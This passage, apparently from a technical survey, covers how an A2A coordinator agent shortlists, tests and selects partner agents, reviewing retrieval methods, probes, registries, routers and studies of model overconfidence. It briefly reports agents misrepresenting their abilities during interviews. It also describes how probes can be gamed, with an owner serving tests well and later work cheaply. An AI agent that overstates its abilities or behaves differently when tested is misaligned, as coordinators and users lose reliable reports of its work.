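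That same month, *The A2A Standard* (2026) reported a check by API Evangelist, which tracks companies that let outside programs use their services. It probed every reachable host in its catalogue of 22,341 and found cards from 65 organisations, or about 0.3%. It judged that software following the standard could read only ten of them. In the others, some fields had the wrong structure, or there was nothing at the standard path. Owners get no error message when they publish a faulty card, so many probably don't know about the fault. The ten organisations with readable cards scored lower on general technical maturity than the 41 that got theirs wrong. API Evangelist's explanation is that the stronger companies adopted the standard first and have received no warning since.

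A few weeks later, on 21 September 2026, the sister site APIs.io listed 421 providers with a card in *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*. They offered 2,667 skills between them, and the site rated 258 of the cards as conformant. The two sites may not have checked the same hosts, and APIs.io invites providers to add themselves, so the apparent sixfold rise may not all be real.

The ratings are also doubtful because APIs.io marks a card down for using the field supportedInterfaces, which it treats as a mistaken substitute for an older field. Version 1.0 requires supportedInterfaces, so some of the 124 cards that failed a major check may well be correct. Many of the cards that passed declare version 0.3. If API Evangelist applied the same test in August, its figure of ten is also too low.

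A much wider probe of 36.1 million domains found 310 valid cards. All these counts exclude agents that companies keep behind a login, and they are much smaller than the 9,759 agents that Wu and colleagues gathered from commercial platforms. The open pool that A2A coordinators can reach through public cards probably contains a few hundred agents now. A model could read the names and descriptions of 421 agents in about 27,000 tokens, based on the 64 tokens per agent in the tests below. Shortlisting methods matter more for large platforms, and for the open pool if it grows as its backers expect.

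### From a registry to a shortlist

The coordinator should search for the subtask and leave out the user's original question. "Should we keep this supplier?" would bring up agents for procurement, while "historical flood records for a site in Brazil" has some chance of finding River Archive. The search then goes roughly as follows:

1. Discard agents that fail a fixed requirement. The translator has to accept the file format of the filings, for example, and the card lists the formats it takes.
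2. Give each remaining agent a score for how well its description fits the subtask.
3. Sort the agents by score and keep the top *K*, where *K* is a limit set in advance.
4. Pass those *K* descriptions to the model, which makes the final choice.

The methods below differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

### Matching words

BM25 is a long-established formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. For each shared word, it adds

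*w* × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*))

to the document's score. Here *w* is a weight that is higher for rarer words, *f* is the number of times the word appears in the document, and *L* is the document's length divided by the average length. The constants *k* and *b* are often set to 1.2 and 0.75.

With those settings, a word that appears once in a card of average length counts for its weight *w*. Two appearances count for 1.38 times *w*, ten count for 1.96 times *w*, and the total can never exceed 2.2 times *w*, so an owner gains little by repeating "flood". Long cards get less credit for each word because they match more words by chance. In a card of twice the average length, a single mention counts for 0.71 times *w*.

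Maldonado Cárdenas, Astudillo and da Fonseca (2026), in *SSR*, propose a simpler score made for Agent Cards, the Structural Signal Retriever. It takes single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the card's name, description, skills and similar fields. It drops common words such as "the" and keeps at most 64 terms per card. The score of a card is the sum of *idf(s)* over every term *s* that the card shares with the query, where

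*idf(s)* = log((*N* + 1) / (*df(s)* + 1)) + 1.

*N* is the number of cards in the registry, *df(s)* is the number of cards that contain the term, and *idf* stands for inverse document frequency. Unlike BM25, SSR ignores how often a term appears on a card.

Suppose a registry holds 1,000 cards, and "flood" appears on 9 of them and "records" on 400. With natural logarithms, the weight of "flood" is log(1,001/10) + 1 = 5.61 and the weight of "records" is log(1,001/401) + 1 = 1.91. A card containing both words scores 7.52, and a card containing only "flood" scores 5.61. But a card that doesn't mention floods and shares three terms as common as "records" with the query scores 5.74, so it ranks above the card containing only "flood".

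This can happen easily with a card that lists many skills. The longest card on the APIs.io list offers 116 skills, all about company data from official registers, mostly European. A request about a Brazilian company's filings could share several ordinary words with it, and SSR has no correction for length apart from the limit of 64 terms. But 116 skills are unlikely to fit within that limit, so some may be left out of the search altogether.

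An inverted index makes the search fast. For each term, the registry stores a list of the cards that contain it, like the index of a book. SSR looks up the query's terms and scores only the cards on those lists. Skipping the other cards doesn't change the results, because they would all score zero. In a test on 8.8 million short texts, the index reduced the number of texts SSR had to score to about 287,000 per query and cut the average time from 70 seconds to less than one second.

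Over 6,980 queries on the same collection, BM25's top ten results contained 38.9% of the relevant texts, compared with 33.8% for SSR. Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues accept that BM25 was better at finding the right text, but recommend SSR partly because each score can be traced to the terms that produced it. That is a weak reason to prefer SSR, since a BM25 score is also a sum over matched words and can be traced in the same way.

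### Matching meaning

Word matching fails if the card's owner and the coordinator use different words. An agent's offer of "inundation histories" shares no words with a request for flood records. If a Brazilian agent described itself in Portuguese, SSR would also garble some of the words, because it recognises only unaccented letters and digits. It would cut *inundação* ("flood") down to "inunda".

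Embedding search compares meanings instead. A model turns each description into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The registry computes the vectors for all its cards in advance. When a request arrives, the registry computes the request's vector and returns the cards whose vectors are closest to it, usually measured by angle. "Flood records" and "inundation histories" should land close together, and the Portuguese card should land near them if the model is multilingual.

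Searching by meaning can match too loosely. An archive of floods from 1980 to 2000 and another that starts in 2000 will have similar vectors because they share a subject, although only one may cover the year needed. It is also harder to explain why a search by meaning ranked a card first. Registries can combine the two methods, and Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues suggest using SSR for a first selection that takes little computation, then a search by meaning to reorder it.

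An agent with many abilities is harder to find because a single vector represents all of them. For example, an insurance agent that assesses property risk might also have an excellent flood database. Its description is mostly about insurance, so a search for flood records may rank it low. Tool-to-Agent Retrieval, a method from Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2025), gives every tool its own vector alongside the agents' vectors and links each tool to the agent that has it. The search can then match the flood database and follow the link to the insurance agent.

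That requires a list of each agent's tools. The developer of a built-in team has one, but an A2A coordinator generally doesn't, because the Agent Card lists skills but not tools. The nearest equivalent would be to give each skill its own vector. This would also help the agent with 116 skills, though owners could then give their agents more chances to appear in a search by listing more skills.

### What a shortlist saves

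Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues ran two experiments that compared showing the model a shortlist with showing it the full catalogue. In both, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, made the final choice.

The first experiment used 1,000 artificial Agent Cards and 250 generated requests, each with one correct agent. Of the cards, 150 were near-copies of others, with the same speciality but different operating details. SSR shortlisted up to ten candidates. With all 1,000 agents in the registry, it cut the average prompt from 63,645 tokens to 767, the average time per choice from 2.6 seconds to 0.8, and the cost from about one cent to about a hundredth of a cent.

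The model picked the correct agent every time from SSR's shortlist and 97.6% of the time from the full catalogue. Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues rightly do not treat this difference as evidence that a shortlist is more accurate. They generated the requests from the same kinds of skills and details as the cards, so the requests probably share much more wording with the cards than a real request would share with a card written by someone else.

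The second experiment used natural text. There was no large public set of Agent Cards with known right answers, so the experiment used passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web texts and search queries, instead. A choice counted as correct if the passage was relevant to the query. SSR and BM25 could each shortlist up to 20 candidates, and each figure is based on 200 queries.

| Candidates in the registry | Correct with full catalogue | Correct with SSR | Correct with BM25 | Tokens, full catalogue | Tokens, SSR |
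|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 8,154 | 444 |
| 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 40,705 | 1,125 |
| 1,000 | 95.5% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 81,368 | 1,386 |
| 5,000 | 0% | 88.5% | 89.5% | About 448,000 | 1,690 |

With 100 or 500 candidates, the model did slightly better when it read the full catalogue, because a shortlist sometimes leaves out the right answer. With 1,000, the methods performed about equally well. With 5,000, all 200 full-catalogue calls failed because the prompt was several times longer than GPT-4o-mini can accept, so this result reflects the model's input limit more than agent selection. Some newer models that accept a million tokens could read such a prompt, but even at GPT-4o-mini's low price, each choice would cost 6.7 cents, over 250 times as much as with SSR's shortlist.

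At 5,000 candidates, SSR and BM25 differ by two queries out of 200, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the saving comes from having a shortlist at all, and BM25, an old formula, produces one just as well. This helps anyone who runs a registry, because BM25 is already built into ordinary database software.

In 10 of SSR's 23 failures at that size, the search left every relevant passage off the shortlist. In the other 13, the shortlist included a relevant passage but the model picked something else. With BM25, the search left out every relevant passage in 6 cases, and the model chose wrongly in another 15. A stronger model would probably make fewer wrong choices, but it couldn't recover passages the search had already dropped.

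These tests use web passages in place of Agent Cards, and a passage that answers the query is a correct result by definition. An agent whose card matches the request may still be unable to do the work, so the tests measure only how well a search finds the right description.

### How long the shortlist should be

A higher *K* makes the search less likely to drop the right agent, but it lengthens the prompt and gives the model more wrong agents to choose from. Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues tried limits of 5, 10, 20 and 50 on 1,000 further queries. They looked for the lowest limit that came within 2 percentage points of the best result at every registry size, which was 20. At 5,000 candidates, a limit of 20 kept a relevant passage on the shortlist for 94.1% of queries. Raising it to 50 added only 1.8 points but increased the average shortlist from 18 candidates to 41.

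Taking only the top result would be much riskier, because the coordinator would often hire the wrong agent. In a simulation with 4,000 agents, the best of three search methods ranked the right agent first 58% of the time, and the other two did so 35% and 36% of the time.

The best limit also depends on the request. Suppose the limit is 20. If one card scores 12 and the next scores 4, the coordinator hardly needs the other 18. If thirty translators score about the same, ten of them are dropped more or less arbitrarily. SSR breaks exact ties by the number of matched terms and then by the agent's identifier, which has nothing to do with quality. Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues suggest adjusting the limit to the spread of scores, with a fixed maximum to keep the prompt short.

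Errors add up when a task needs several partners. If each search and choice succeeded 88.5% of the time, as with SSR at 5,000 candidates, and the errors were independent, the assistant would find the right agents for all three outside subtasks 69% of the time. If one agent handled the flood records and another handled both the translation and the debt calculation, the success rate would rise to 78%, provided the combined agent was as easy to find.

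## Testing a candidate before giving it work

The company's assistant now has a shortlist of agents whose owners describe them as suited to the flood search. Before it assigns the search to one of them, it can give them all the same small trial task, or probe, and compare the results.

### Why a description is weak evidence

An agent's skill depends on its model, its tools and its prompt (the standing instructions from its owner). Two flood agents can run on the same model and still differ in skill because one has a better archive. An agent with an excellent archive can still give useless answers if its prompt tells it to keep every reply to one sentence. *Work Agents* (2026) adds to this list how a system organises its progress on a job and checks its own results. An Agent Card, which the owner writes, shows little about these factors.

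*AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared benchmark scores with signs of popularity, such as downloads and installs, for 50 agents and found almost no correlation (0.05). However, the study gave every agent without a published score a neutral 0.5, which could hide a real relationship, and it counted closed products as having no adoption where none could be observed. The safest reading is that nobody has yet shown popularity to be a good guide to an agent's performance.

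### Searching for agents that can do the work

With AgentSearchBench, Wu and colleagues also measured how often a search finds agents that succeed, rather than agents whose descriptions match. They could run 7,867 of the 9,759 agents programmatically. GPT-5.2 wrote 2,952 concrete queries, such as a request for a mind map of a particular *Nature* article, and 500 of these combined several subtasks. It also wrote 259 high-level descriptions, such as "Monitor, summarize, and compare news and web sources". Each description represents about ten concrete queries, and an agent's score on the description is the average of its scores on those queries.

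Each query went to the 20 agents that seemed to match it best, for a total of 66,740 runs. A model graded every answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as success.

NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) scores a ranking from 0 to 100 by how near the top the capable agents appear. NDCG@5 counts only the first five places. On concrete queries, the best search method was ToolRet, which was trained to find tools, with an NDCG@5 of 37.5. On high-level descriptions, the best was BGE, a general embedding model, with 23.1.

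Those two figures probably describe only the first place in the ranking. In every row of the results table, the NDCG@5 score is identical to the percentage of correct agents, as happens when a ranking has only one place. The next column, with best scores of 31.7 and 20.1, fits a five-place ranking better. On either reading, the top-ranked agent had usually not succeeded.

High-level descriptions did much worse than concrete queries on a second measure, whether the top 20 includes a capable agent for every part of the task. ToolRet did this for about 58% of the concrete queries, but no method did it for more than 3.4% of the high-level descriptions. This is evidence for searching by subtask instead of by the user's original question.

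The exact scores are hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues chose the 20 agents to run by combining three of the search methods they were testing, BM25, BGE and ToolRet. On concrete queries, each of the three then came first among methods of its own type. Another method might have found capable agents that these three missed, but nobody ran those agents, so the method presumably got no credit for them.

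GPT-5.2 also wrote the queries from the agents' documentation, so the queries and documentation probably share wording. As a check, Wu and colleagues tried 200 real questions from two other benchmarks, one of expert academic questions and one of financial research. Scores were lower, which they attribute to the pool perhaps having no suitable agent for some questions. They also say the methods kept roughly the same order, but BM25, which matches words, fell much further than the others. Its top-five score was 84% of ToolRet's on the generated queries, 11% on the academic questions and 32% on the financial ones. Word matching seems to benefit a good deal when queries are written from the agents' descriptions.

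The grading looks sounder. Three annotators with PhD-level training in AI judged 500 of the runs, and their verdicts matched the model's 96.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93. This shows that the model identifies satisfactory answers about as well as an educated reader does. Both might still miss a plausible factual error, such as a wrong water level for a Brazilian river.

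The last feature matters most for testing. If an agent succeeded at something its documentation didn't mention, Wu and colleagues gave it only partial credit, such as half, because they consider such successes less reliable. They may be right, but the discount favours methods that read descriptions and gives too little credit to trial tasks that uncover undocumented skills.

### How a probe works

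Wu and colleagues tested probes on 100 of the high-level descriptions. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model writes trial tasks that fit the request.
2. The coordinator runs every candidate on the same trial tasks.
3. A model reads the answers side by side and grades each from 1 to 5.
4. The ranking method takes the grades into account along with the descriptions and puts the candidates in a new order.

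| Ranking method | NDCG@5 without probes | NDCG@5 with probes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Reranker v2 | 57.93 | 58.16 | +0.40% |
| Tool-Rank 8B | 60.82 | 61.71 | +1.46% |
| Qwen Reranker 4B | 60.96 | 61.91 | +1.56% |
| RankGPT with GPT-5.2 | 61.25 | 59.60 | −2.69% |

According to the paper's abstract, such signals can "substantially improve ranking quality", but that is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Three methods gained less than one point each, and the strongest method's score fell. By comparison, on all 259 descriptions, the same four methods scored between 61 and 65 from documentation alone, at least 12 points above the 48.3 for a random order. With 100 descriptions, the small changes from probing could also be chance.

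The results were better when the candidates' grades on a probe differed a lot, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that 60% of flood agents are good and get 90% of requests right, while the rest are poor and get 30% right. A flood agent picked at random then succeeds 66% of the time. If the probe is as hard as the real work, a candidate that passes has an 82% chance of being good and will succeed at the real work 79% of the time. If the probe is so easy that good agents pass it 95% of the time and poor ones 90%, a candidate that passes will succeed 67% of the time, barely more often than one picked at random.

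Most models can answer a question about a famous flood without an archive, so it is a weak test of whether an agent has one. It would be better to ask for the peak level of a minor river in a year for which the company already has the figure. Only an agent with real records is likely to get it right, and the assistant can check the answer against that figure instead of asking a model whether it looks convincing.

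Checkable tasks are fairly common, at least in work that benchmarks cover. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing why agents fail, surveyed 45,811 benchmark tasks and found that a program could judge the outcome of 88.1% of them. Most of the tasks that needed a model as judge were in tests with simulated users.

One trial is also a noisy measurement. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had three models attempt each of 189 command-line tasks 32 times. On the easier of two task sets, the small model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 42% of its attempts but solved 85% of the tasks at least once. A single success may therefore come from an agent that usually fails at that task.

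### Asking the candidate what it can do

The coordinator or registry can also interview an agent about the job. Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) tried this in *AgentHub* as part of a design for an agent registry. They set up eight working A2A agents in four pairs with overlapping skills and wrote 24 queries that more than one agent could plausibly handle. One query was for an agent to diagnose crashes that happen only when many users are active at once. Several debugging agents might have handled this, but only one counted as the correct choice.

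The system first ranked the agents with a text search of their cards, then interviewed the top candidates to check whether their abilities fit the request.

| | Correct agent ranked first | Correct agent in the top three | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search alone | 83.3% | 95.8% | 0.57 seconds |
| Text search and interviews | 73.6% | 98.6% | 101 seconds |

The interviews made the first choice worse and took almost 180 times as long. Pautsch and colleagues present them as a way to gather evidence about the agents rather than improve the ranking, but evidence that leads to worse choices is of little use. They also observed agents misrepresenting their abilities and plan to test for this deliberately.

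The test was small, so a difference of 10 percentage points amounts to between two and three queries. The labels also put the interviews at a disadvantage. The researchers decided which agent in each pair was correct from what each was meant to do, without running them on the queries. If an interview revealed that the other agent could do the job equally well, choosing it still counted as a mistake.

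An interview relies on agents judging their own abilities accurately, and most of the evidence suggests they do this poorly. Suvarna and colleagues had each model estimate its chance of success from the task description alone. The estimates below are each model's actual success rate on the easier task set plus its average overestimate.

| Model | Actual success per attempt | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
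| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% |

A coordinator that relied on these estimates would rank the weakest model second. The same is true on the harder task set. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but Qwen3.5-9B solved it in none of its 32 attempts and GLM-5.2 in 26. The estimates are still somewhat useful. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

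Larger models have the same problem. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 difficult programming tasks. Before starting, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it solved 22% of the tasks. The models were still overconfident when they reviewed the finished work. GPT's estimate was then 73% against an actual 35%, Gemini's was 77% against 22%, and Claude's was 61% against 27%.

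Looking for agreement among several agents was no better. Before the work began, the three models agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When Kaddour and colleagues instead told the reviewing agents to look for bugs in the finished work, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

If every agent exaggerated its ability by the same amount, overconfidence wouldn't change how they rank. It would also matter less if agents could tell easy jobs from hard ones. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that most models do this better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at it, except in the Claude family.

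Barkan and colleagues also offered models nine programming jobs in sequence, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. Each job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, began turning down about half the offers, and made money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and roughly broke even. All the models decided sensibly given their own estimates of success, so the bad decisions came from the estimates.

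Training can make models better at judging whether they can answer a question. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) rewarded small open models for correctly predicting whether they could answer a question or should pass it to a stronger system. For one model with 4 billion parameters, a score that weighs both kinds of decision equally rose from 0.51 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 on science, and the model still answered questions as well as before. This training could help a coordinator decide when it needs a partner. It helps less with partners from an open pool, because their owners lose work each time their agents report that they can't do a job.

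### Registries that test agents

A registry can test an agent once and share the result, so that each coordinator doesn't have to repeat most of the work. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) describes a registry built on Amazon's cloud service, where an agent's status depends on its test scores. A new agent starts as a draft that coordinators can't find. It becomes approved if it reaches minimum scores, including 0.90 for correctness and 0.70 for helpfulness. Publication requires good scores over several rounds and a person's signature. If a later score falls too low, or a better version arrives, the registry marks the agent as deprecated and eventually retires it.

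Kang and Wang tried the system on six agents for personnel questions, with five test prompts each, and four of the agents reached publication. They only simulated a demotion, and they list one agent as passing with a correctness of 0.80, which is below their own threshold. The trial is therefore little more than a demonstration of the system.

Nova Pro, the model behind two of the agents, scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions but 0.22 in longer conversations. An A2A partner may have to ask questions and handle the replies, so testing it with one message and one answer can miss the part of the job it does badly.

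Five prompts are also too few for a threshold of 0.90, even when the registry enforces it. An agent that is right 70% of the time will answer all five correctly in 17% of tests. If owners can resubmit a rejected agent as often as they like, most such agents will eventually pass.

Retesting was cheap: four rounds a month cost $2.10 per agent, compared with $84 for 10,000 ordinary requests to the most expensive model. At $2.10 each, testing all 7,867 agents that Wu and colleagues could run would cost about $16,500 a month. That estimate covers only the model that grades the answers, so running the agents and writing harder tests would add to it.

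Shared test results are useful only if coordinators can trust them. In Pautsch and colleagues' design, the registry links each result to an exact version of the agent's description and stores the test's settings, inputs and outputs, so anyone who doubts a score can rerun the test.

### When a probe is worth its cost

A coordinator that runs its own probes pays for the candidates' work and the grading, and the probes delay the subtask. Writing a good probe also takes time. *ProbeAgent* allows up to five rounds or 30 minutes to construct one, although its probes are designed to diagnose failures and are probably more elaborate than a coordinator needs.

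If each probe of the flood agents described earlier costs $0.50, and the assistant tests one candidate after another until one passes, it needs about 1.5 probes on average, or $0.76. This raises the chance of success on the real job from 66% to 79%. The probes therefore save money on average if a failed job costs the company more than about $5.80.

The assistant could also require two passes in a row. That raises the chance of success to 86% and the average cost to $1.59, and requiring the second pass is worthwhile only if a failure costs more than about $12.30. Bad flood records could lead the company to keep a supplier whose plant floods every few years, so here even a third pass would probably be worth the money. For a rough translation of a single letter, the assistant should use the top candidate without testing it.

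These calculations hold only if the assistant can recognise a wrong answer to the probe, each attempt is independent, and new candidates don't run out. They also leave out the information a probe reveals. If the assistant asks six unfamiliar agents about the river beside the plant, their owners can all learn which site interests the company. Asking about another river with similar records tests the same skill without revealing the site.

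### After the test

An agent can do well on the test and badly on the job, even if its model doesn't recognise the test. For example, its owner could send each new client's first few requests to an expensive model and all later ones to a cheap model. A coordinator would see excellent test results and then mediocre work under the same name.

Probes are harder to game when they are part of real requests. If the assistant needs ten years of flood records and already has reliable figures for two of them, it can ask for all ten and check those two. The flood agent can't tell which years the assistant will check. If three of the ten figures are wrong, checking two years will catch at least one error 53% of the time, and checking four will do so 83% of the time.

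An honest owner may also change the agent after the test. Kang and Wang retest any agent whose last score is more than seven days old, so a bad update can go unnoticed for about a week. Testing each new version doesn't reliably catch these updates sooner, because the owner can replace the model without changing the version number or the description. If a partner's replies suddenly become shorter, faster or different in style, the assistant has reason to test it again.

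## Choosing from the shortlist by model judgement, trained routers or bids

By now the company's assistant has a few candidates for the flood search, each with a description and perhaps a test result. It can ask a language model to pick one, use a router (a program that has learned from past tasks which agent suits which job), or invite the candidates to bid.

| | Model judgement | Trained router | Bids |
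|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A prompt with the subtask and the candidates' descriptions | The task so far, and a vector for each agent | An announcement of the subtask, and offers from interested agents |
| How it works | A language model compares the candidates | A program finds the agent whose vector best matches the task | The coordinator scores the offers by a fixed rule |
| What comes out | One name, usually with a reason | A score for every agent | A winner and a price |
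| Typical failure | Wording or order sways the choice | Agents that weren't in the training data get poor scores | Agents exaggerate their quality |

### Asking a model to choose

The coordinator writes a prompt with the subtask, any fixed requirements, and each candidate's name, description, price and test results. For the flood search, the subtask might be "list every flood within 5 kilometres of these coordinates since 1980". The model replies with one name and usually a short reason. This takes no training, so the coordinator can consider an agent that has just joined the pool. The model can also use details that nobody planned for, such as a remark that an archive leaves out flash floods.

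China's 114 telephone hotline uses this method to choose among agents that have passed a security review and trial runs. In *VISAGENT*, the prompt also includes the regions each agent covers and the caller's known preferences. A preference for one provider can settle the choice between two suitable agents, but it can't override what the caller has just asked for.

Three models each chose agents for 100 test requests. When the prompt listed all 319 agents, they were right 98% or 99% of the time and took 8 to 10 seconds to choose. When a small classifier first picked one of 15 fields, such as travel or law, and the prompt listed only the agents in that field, all three models were right every time and took less than a second. Accuracy rose by only one or two requests, but the shorter delay matters on telephone calls, where callers would otherwise wait in silence for at least eight seconds.

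A model can also name an agent that doesn't exist or has gone offline. *Towards Generalized Routing* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard in MoMA, a system at China Mobile that sends each request to either an agent or a language model. A language model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. MoMA sets the score to minus infinity for tokens that would name an unavailable agent, which makes their probability zero. A coordinator that can't change its model's token scores can check the reply against the shortlist and ask again if the name isn't there.

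### What a model prefers when ability is equal

In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) tested how far the wording of a description can sway a model. In July 2026 they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a task and six candidates and told it to pick one partner. The prompt stated that the candidates had the same model, ability, tools, knowledge, speed and cost, and differed "ONLY in personality and working style". Five candidates were each high in one of the "Big Five" personality traits that psychologists use, and the sixth was balanced. Every trait description paired a strength with a drawback. For example, the conscientious agent "reliably finishes what it starts" but can be slow to depart from a plan. They randomized the candidates' names and the order of the list.

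In 150 trials where the coordinator had no personality of its own, it chose the conscientious candidate 103 times, the open one 33 times and the neurotic one 14 times. It never chose the extraverted, agreeable or balanced candidates. Random selection would have picked each candidate about 25 times. The coordinator chose the open candidate for all 30 creative tasks. It chose the conscientious one for 29 of the 30 tasks in both planning and problem-solving, and for 27 of the 30 tasks on combining information. Analysis tasks were more evenly divided, with 18 going to the conscientious candidate and 11 to the neurotic one, whose description mentions spotting risks and double-checking work.

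In another 225 trials, the coordinator had one of the five marked personalities. It chose a partner like itself 11% of the time, less often than the 17% expected by chance. Conscientious coordinators picked the conscientious candidate in only 29% of trials, usually explaining that a more watchful or inventive partner would supply what they lacked. Across all 375 trials, no coordinator picked the agreeable candidate.

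Wang and colleagues conclude that the model treated personality as a sign of ability even though the prompt said that ability was equal. That is plausible, but the prompt also said that working styles differed, and it is reasonable to prefer someone who double-checks for a job finding flaws. The model also had nothing else to distinguish the candidates, and it couldn't answer that any of them would do. The score of 29 out of 30 therefore shows a consistent preference, but not how strong it was. A model that only slightly preferred the conscientious agent would pick it every time, yet might choose a different agent to save one cent.

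The model's neglect of the agreeable candidate is also hard to judge. Wang and colleagues call it a miscalibration because agreeable people tend to make human teams perform better. But the correlation between agreeableness and team performance is small, at 0.24 in one review and 0.08 in a newer one, and a partner that only has to return a table of floods has little need to be agreeable. Nobody ran the chosen partners on the tasks, so the trials don't show whether the choices were good. They also cover only one model and 15 task texts.

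The result still matters for open pools, because any owner can add "plans before acting" to a card, whether or not it is true. A coordinator can remove remarks about personality before showing the model the descriptions. It can also let the model answer that there is no meaningful difference, and then choose the cheapest candidate. Differences in test results and prices would probably also reduce the effect of wording, but the experiment held both equal.

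### How a router matches tasks to agents

A router chooses an agent by calculation instead of by prompting a model to choose. *Optimal-Agent-Selection* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called STRMAC, in which a large language model turns the information each agent holds into a vector. A much smaller model does the same for the current state of the task, including the results so far. The router then picks the agent whose vector is closest to the task's, as in semantic search.

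For a simple example with two-number vectors, suppose the flood agent's vector is (0, 1), the translator's is (1, 0), and the supplier task's starts at (0.6, 0.8). Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The task's similarity is 0.8 with the flood agent and 0.6 with the translator, so the router calls the flood agent. Once the flood records are in, the router recomputes the task's vector and gets, say, (0.96, 0.28). The translator now scores 0.96 and the flood agent 0.28, so the router calls the translator next.

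The router learns from tasks with known answers. The researchers run the agents in different orders, keep the orders that lead to the right answer, and prefer the one that uses the fewest tokens. For each step they then adjust the small model to reduce

−log( exp(*s(b)*) / Σ exp(*s(a)*) ),

where *s(a)* is the similarity between the task and agent *a*, *b* is the agent that should go next, and the sum runs over all the agents. The fraction is the probability that the router gives to the right agent. It is 55% for the flood agent at the start of the example, and training raises it by turning the task's vector towards the right agent and away from the others.

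Collecting the runs takes the most compute. Five agents can work in 325 different orders, counting those that leave some agents out. STRMAC stops exploring an order as soon as it produces the right answer, and later uses a half-trained router to suggest which orders to try. With five agents, this cut the number of runs to about 15% of the total.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested STRMAC on two tasks. The first was predicting where a hospital patient would go after discharge, with five agents that each saw a different part of the medical record. The second was checking a factual claim when only one agent had the relevant evidence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

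| Task and model | Agents in random order | Best other method | STRMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge, Llama 3.1 70B | 59.6 | 62.4 | 64.0 |
| Discharge, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| Discharge, Qwen2.5 32B | 53.6 | 55.2 | 55.3 |
| Fact-checking, Llama 3.1 70B | 79.2 | 83.2 | 85.2 |
| Fact-checking, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| Fact-checking, Qwen2.5 32B | 48.5 | 72.3 | 72.3 |

The improvement of up to 23.8% reported in the paper's abstract is the gap between STRMAC and a random order in the last row. A method in which the agents discuss the question and try to persuade each other matched STRMAC's 72.3% in that row. STRMAC's lead over the best alternative in each row was two points at most. Its lead was larger in a separate test with GPT-4o, where it scored 89.1% on fact-checking and the next best method scored 83.2%.

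The saving in computation is more impressive. In the last row, STRMAC used 486 tokens per question and the discussion method about 27,800. Most of the saving comes from calling few agents. On the discharge task, STRMAC usually called only the agent that had the summary of the hospital stay. That agent alone scored 62.4%, 51.0% and 56.1% with the three models, so always calling it would have done nearly as well as the router, and slightly better with Qwen. The best fixed choice is therefore a better baseline for a router than a random order, which is easy to beat.

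STRMAC would be difficult to use in an open pool. It makes each agent's vector from the agent's private information, which an A2A partner doesn't reveal. A router could use the Agent Card instead, but it would depend on the owner's claims again. STRMAC also needs many similar tasks with known answers, and the company may review this supplier only once. STRMAC is better suited to a vetted pool that handles the same kinds of request every day.

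### Weighing quality against price

STRMAC considers cost only during training, which favors shorter runs, while MoMA considers it at every choice. For requests that no agent can handle, MoMA's router predicts how well each of several language models would answer, then weighs that prediction against the model's cost. The router learned to predict quality from a judge model's comparisons of two models' answers to the same question.

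To combine quality and cost, MoMA rescales both so that the lowest value among the candidates becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then computes

*w* / (*w* + *b*),

where *b* is a candidate's distance from an imaginary ideal with the highest quality and lowest cost, and *w* is its distance from the opposite corner. The candidate with the highest result wins.

The same rule could rank partner agents. Suppose three translators have predicted scores of 90, 80 and 50 and charge $10, $4 and $1. With equal weights, their results are 0.50, 0.71 and 0.50, so the $4 translator wins. If a fourth translator joins with a score of 91 and a price of $100, the $10 translator looks cheap by comparison and wins with 0.93, while the $4 translator gets 0.82. An irrelevant offer has changed the winner, which is a serious weakness in a pool that anyone can join. A coordinator can avoid this by setting in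 advance how many dollars each point of quality is worth.

Guo and colleagues tested MoMA's choice of models on competition mathematics, programming and short factual questions. When set to prioritize quality, MoMA averaged 70.1 and cost 31% less than the best single model, which averaged 68.6. A fixed rule that sent programming to DeepSeek-R1 and everything else to the best single model would have averaged 71.0, but at a higher cost than MoMA. When MoMA balanced quality and cost, its average dropped to 43.3. A simpler classifier that Guo and colleagues trained for comparison scored 62.7 and cost a little over a third more. They attribute the classifier's good result to the narrow range of tasks in the test.

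The MoMA paper reports how MoMA performs with models, but not how accurately it chooses agents. Choosing a model is easier than choosing an agent, because the operator knows which models are on the list and can test each one as often as necessary.

### Calibrating the coordinator and its partners

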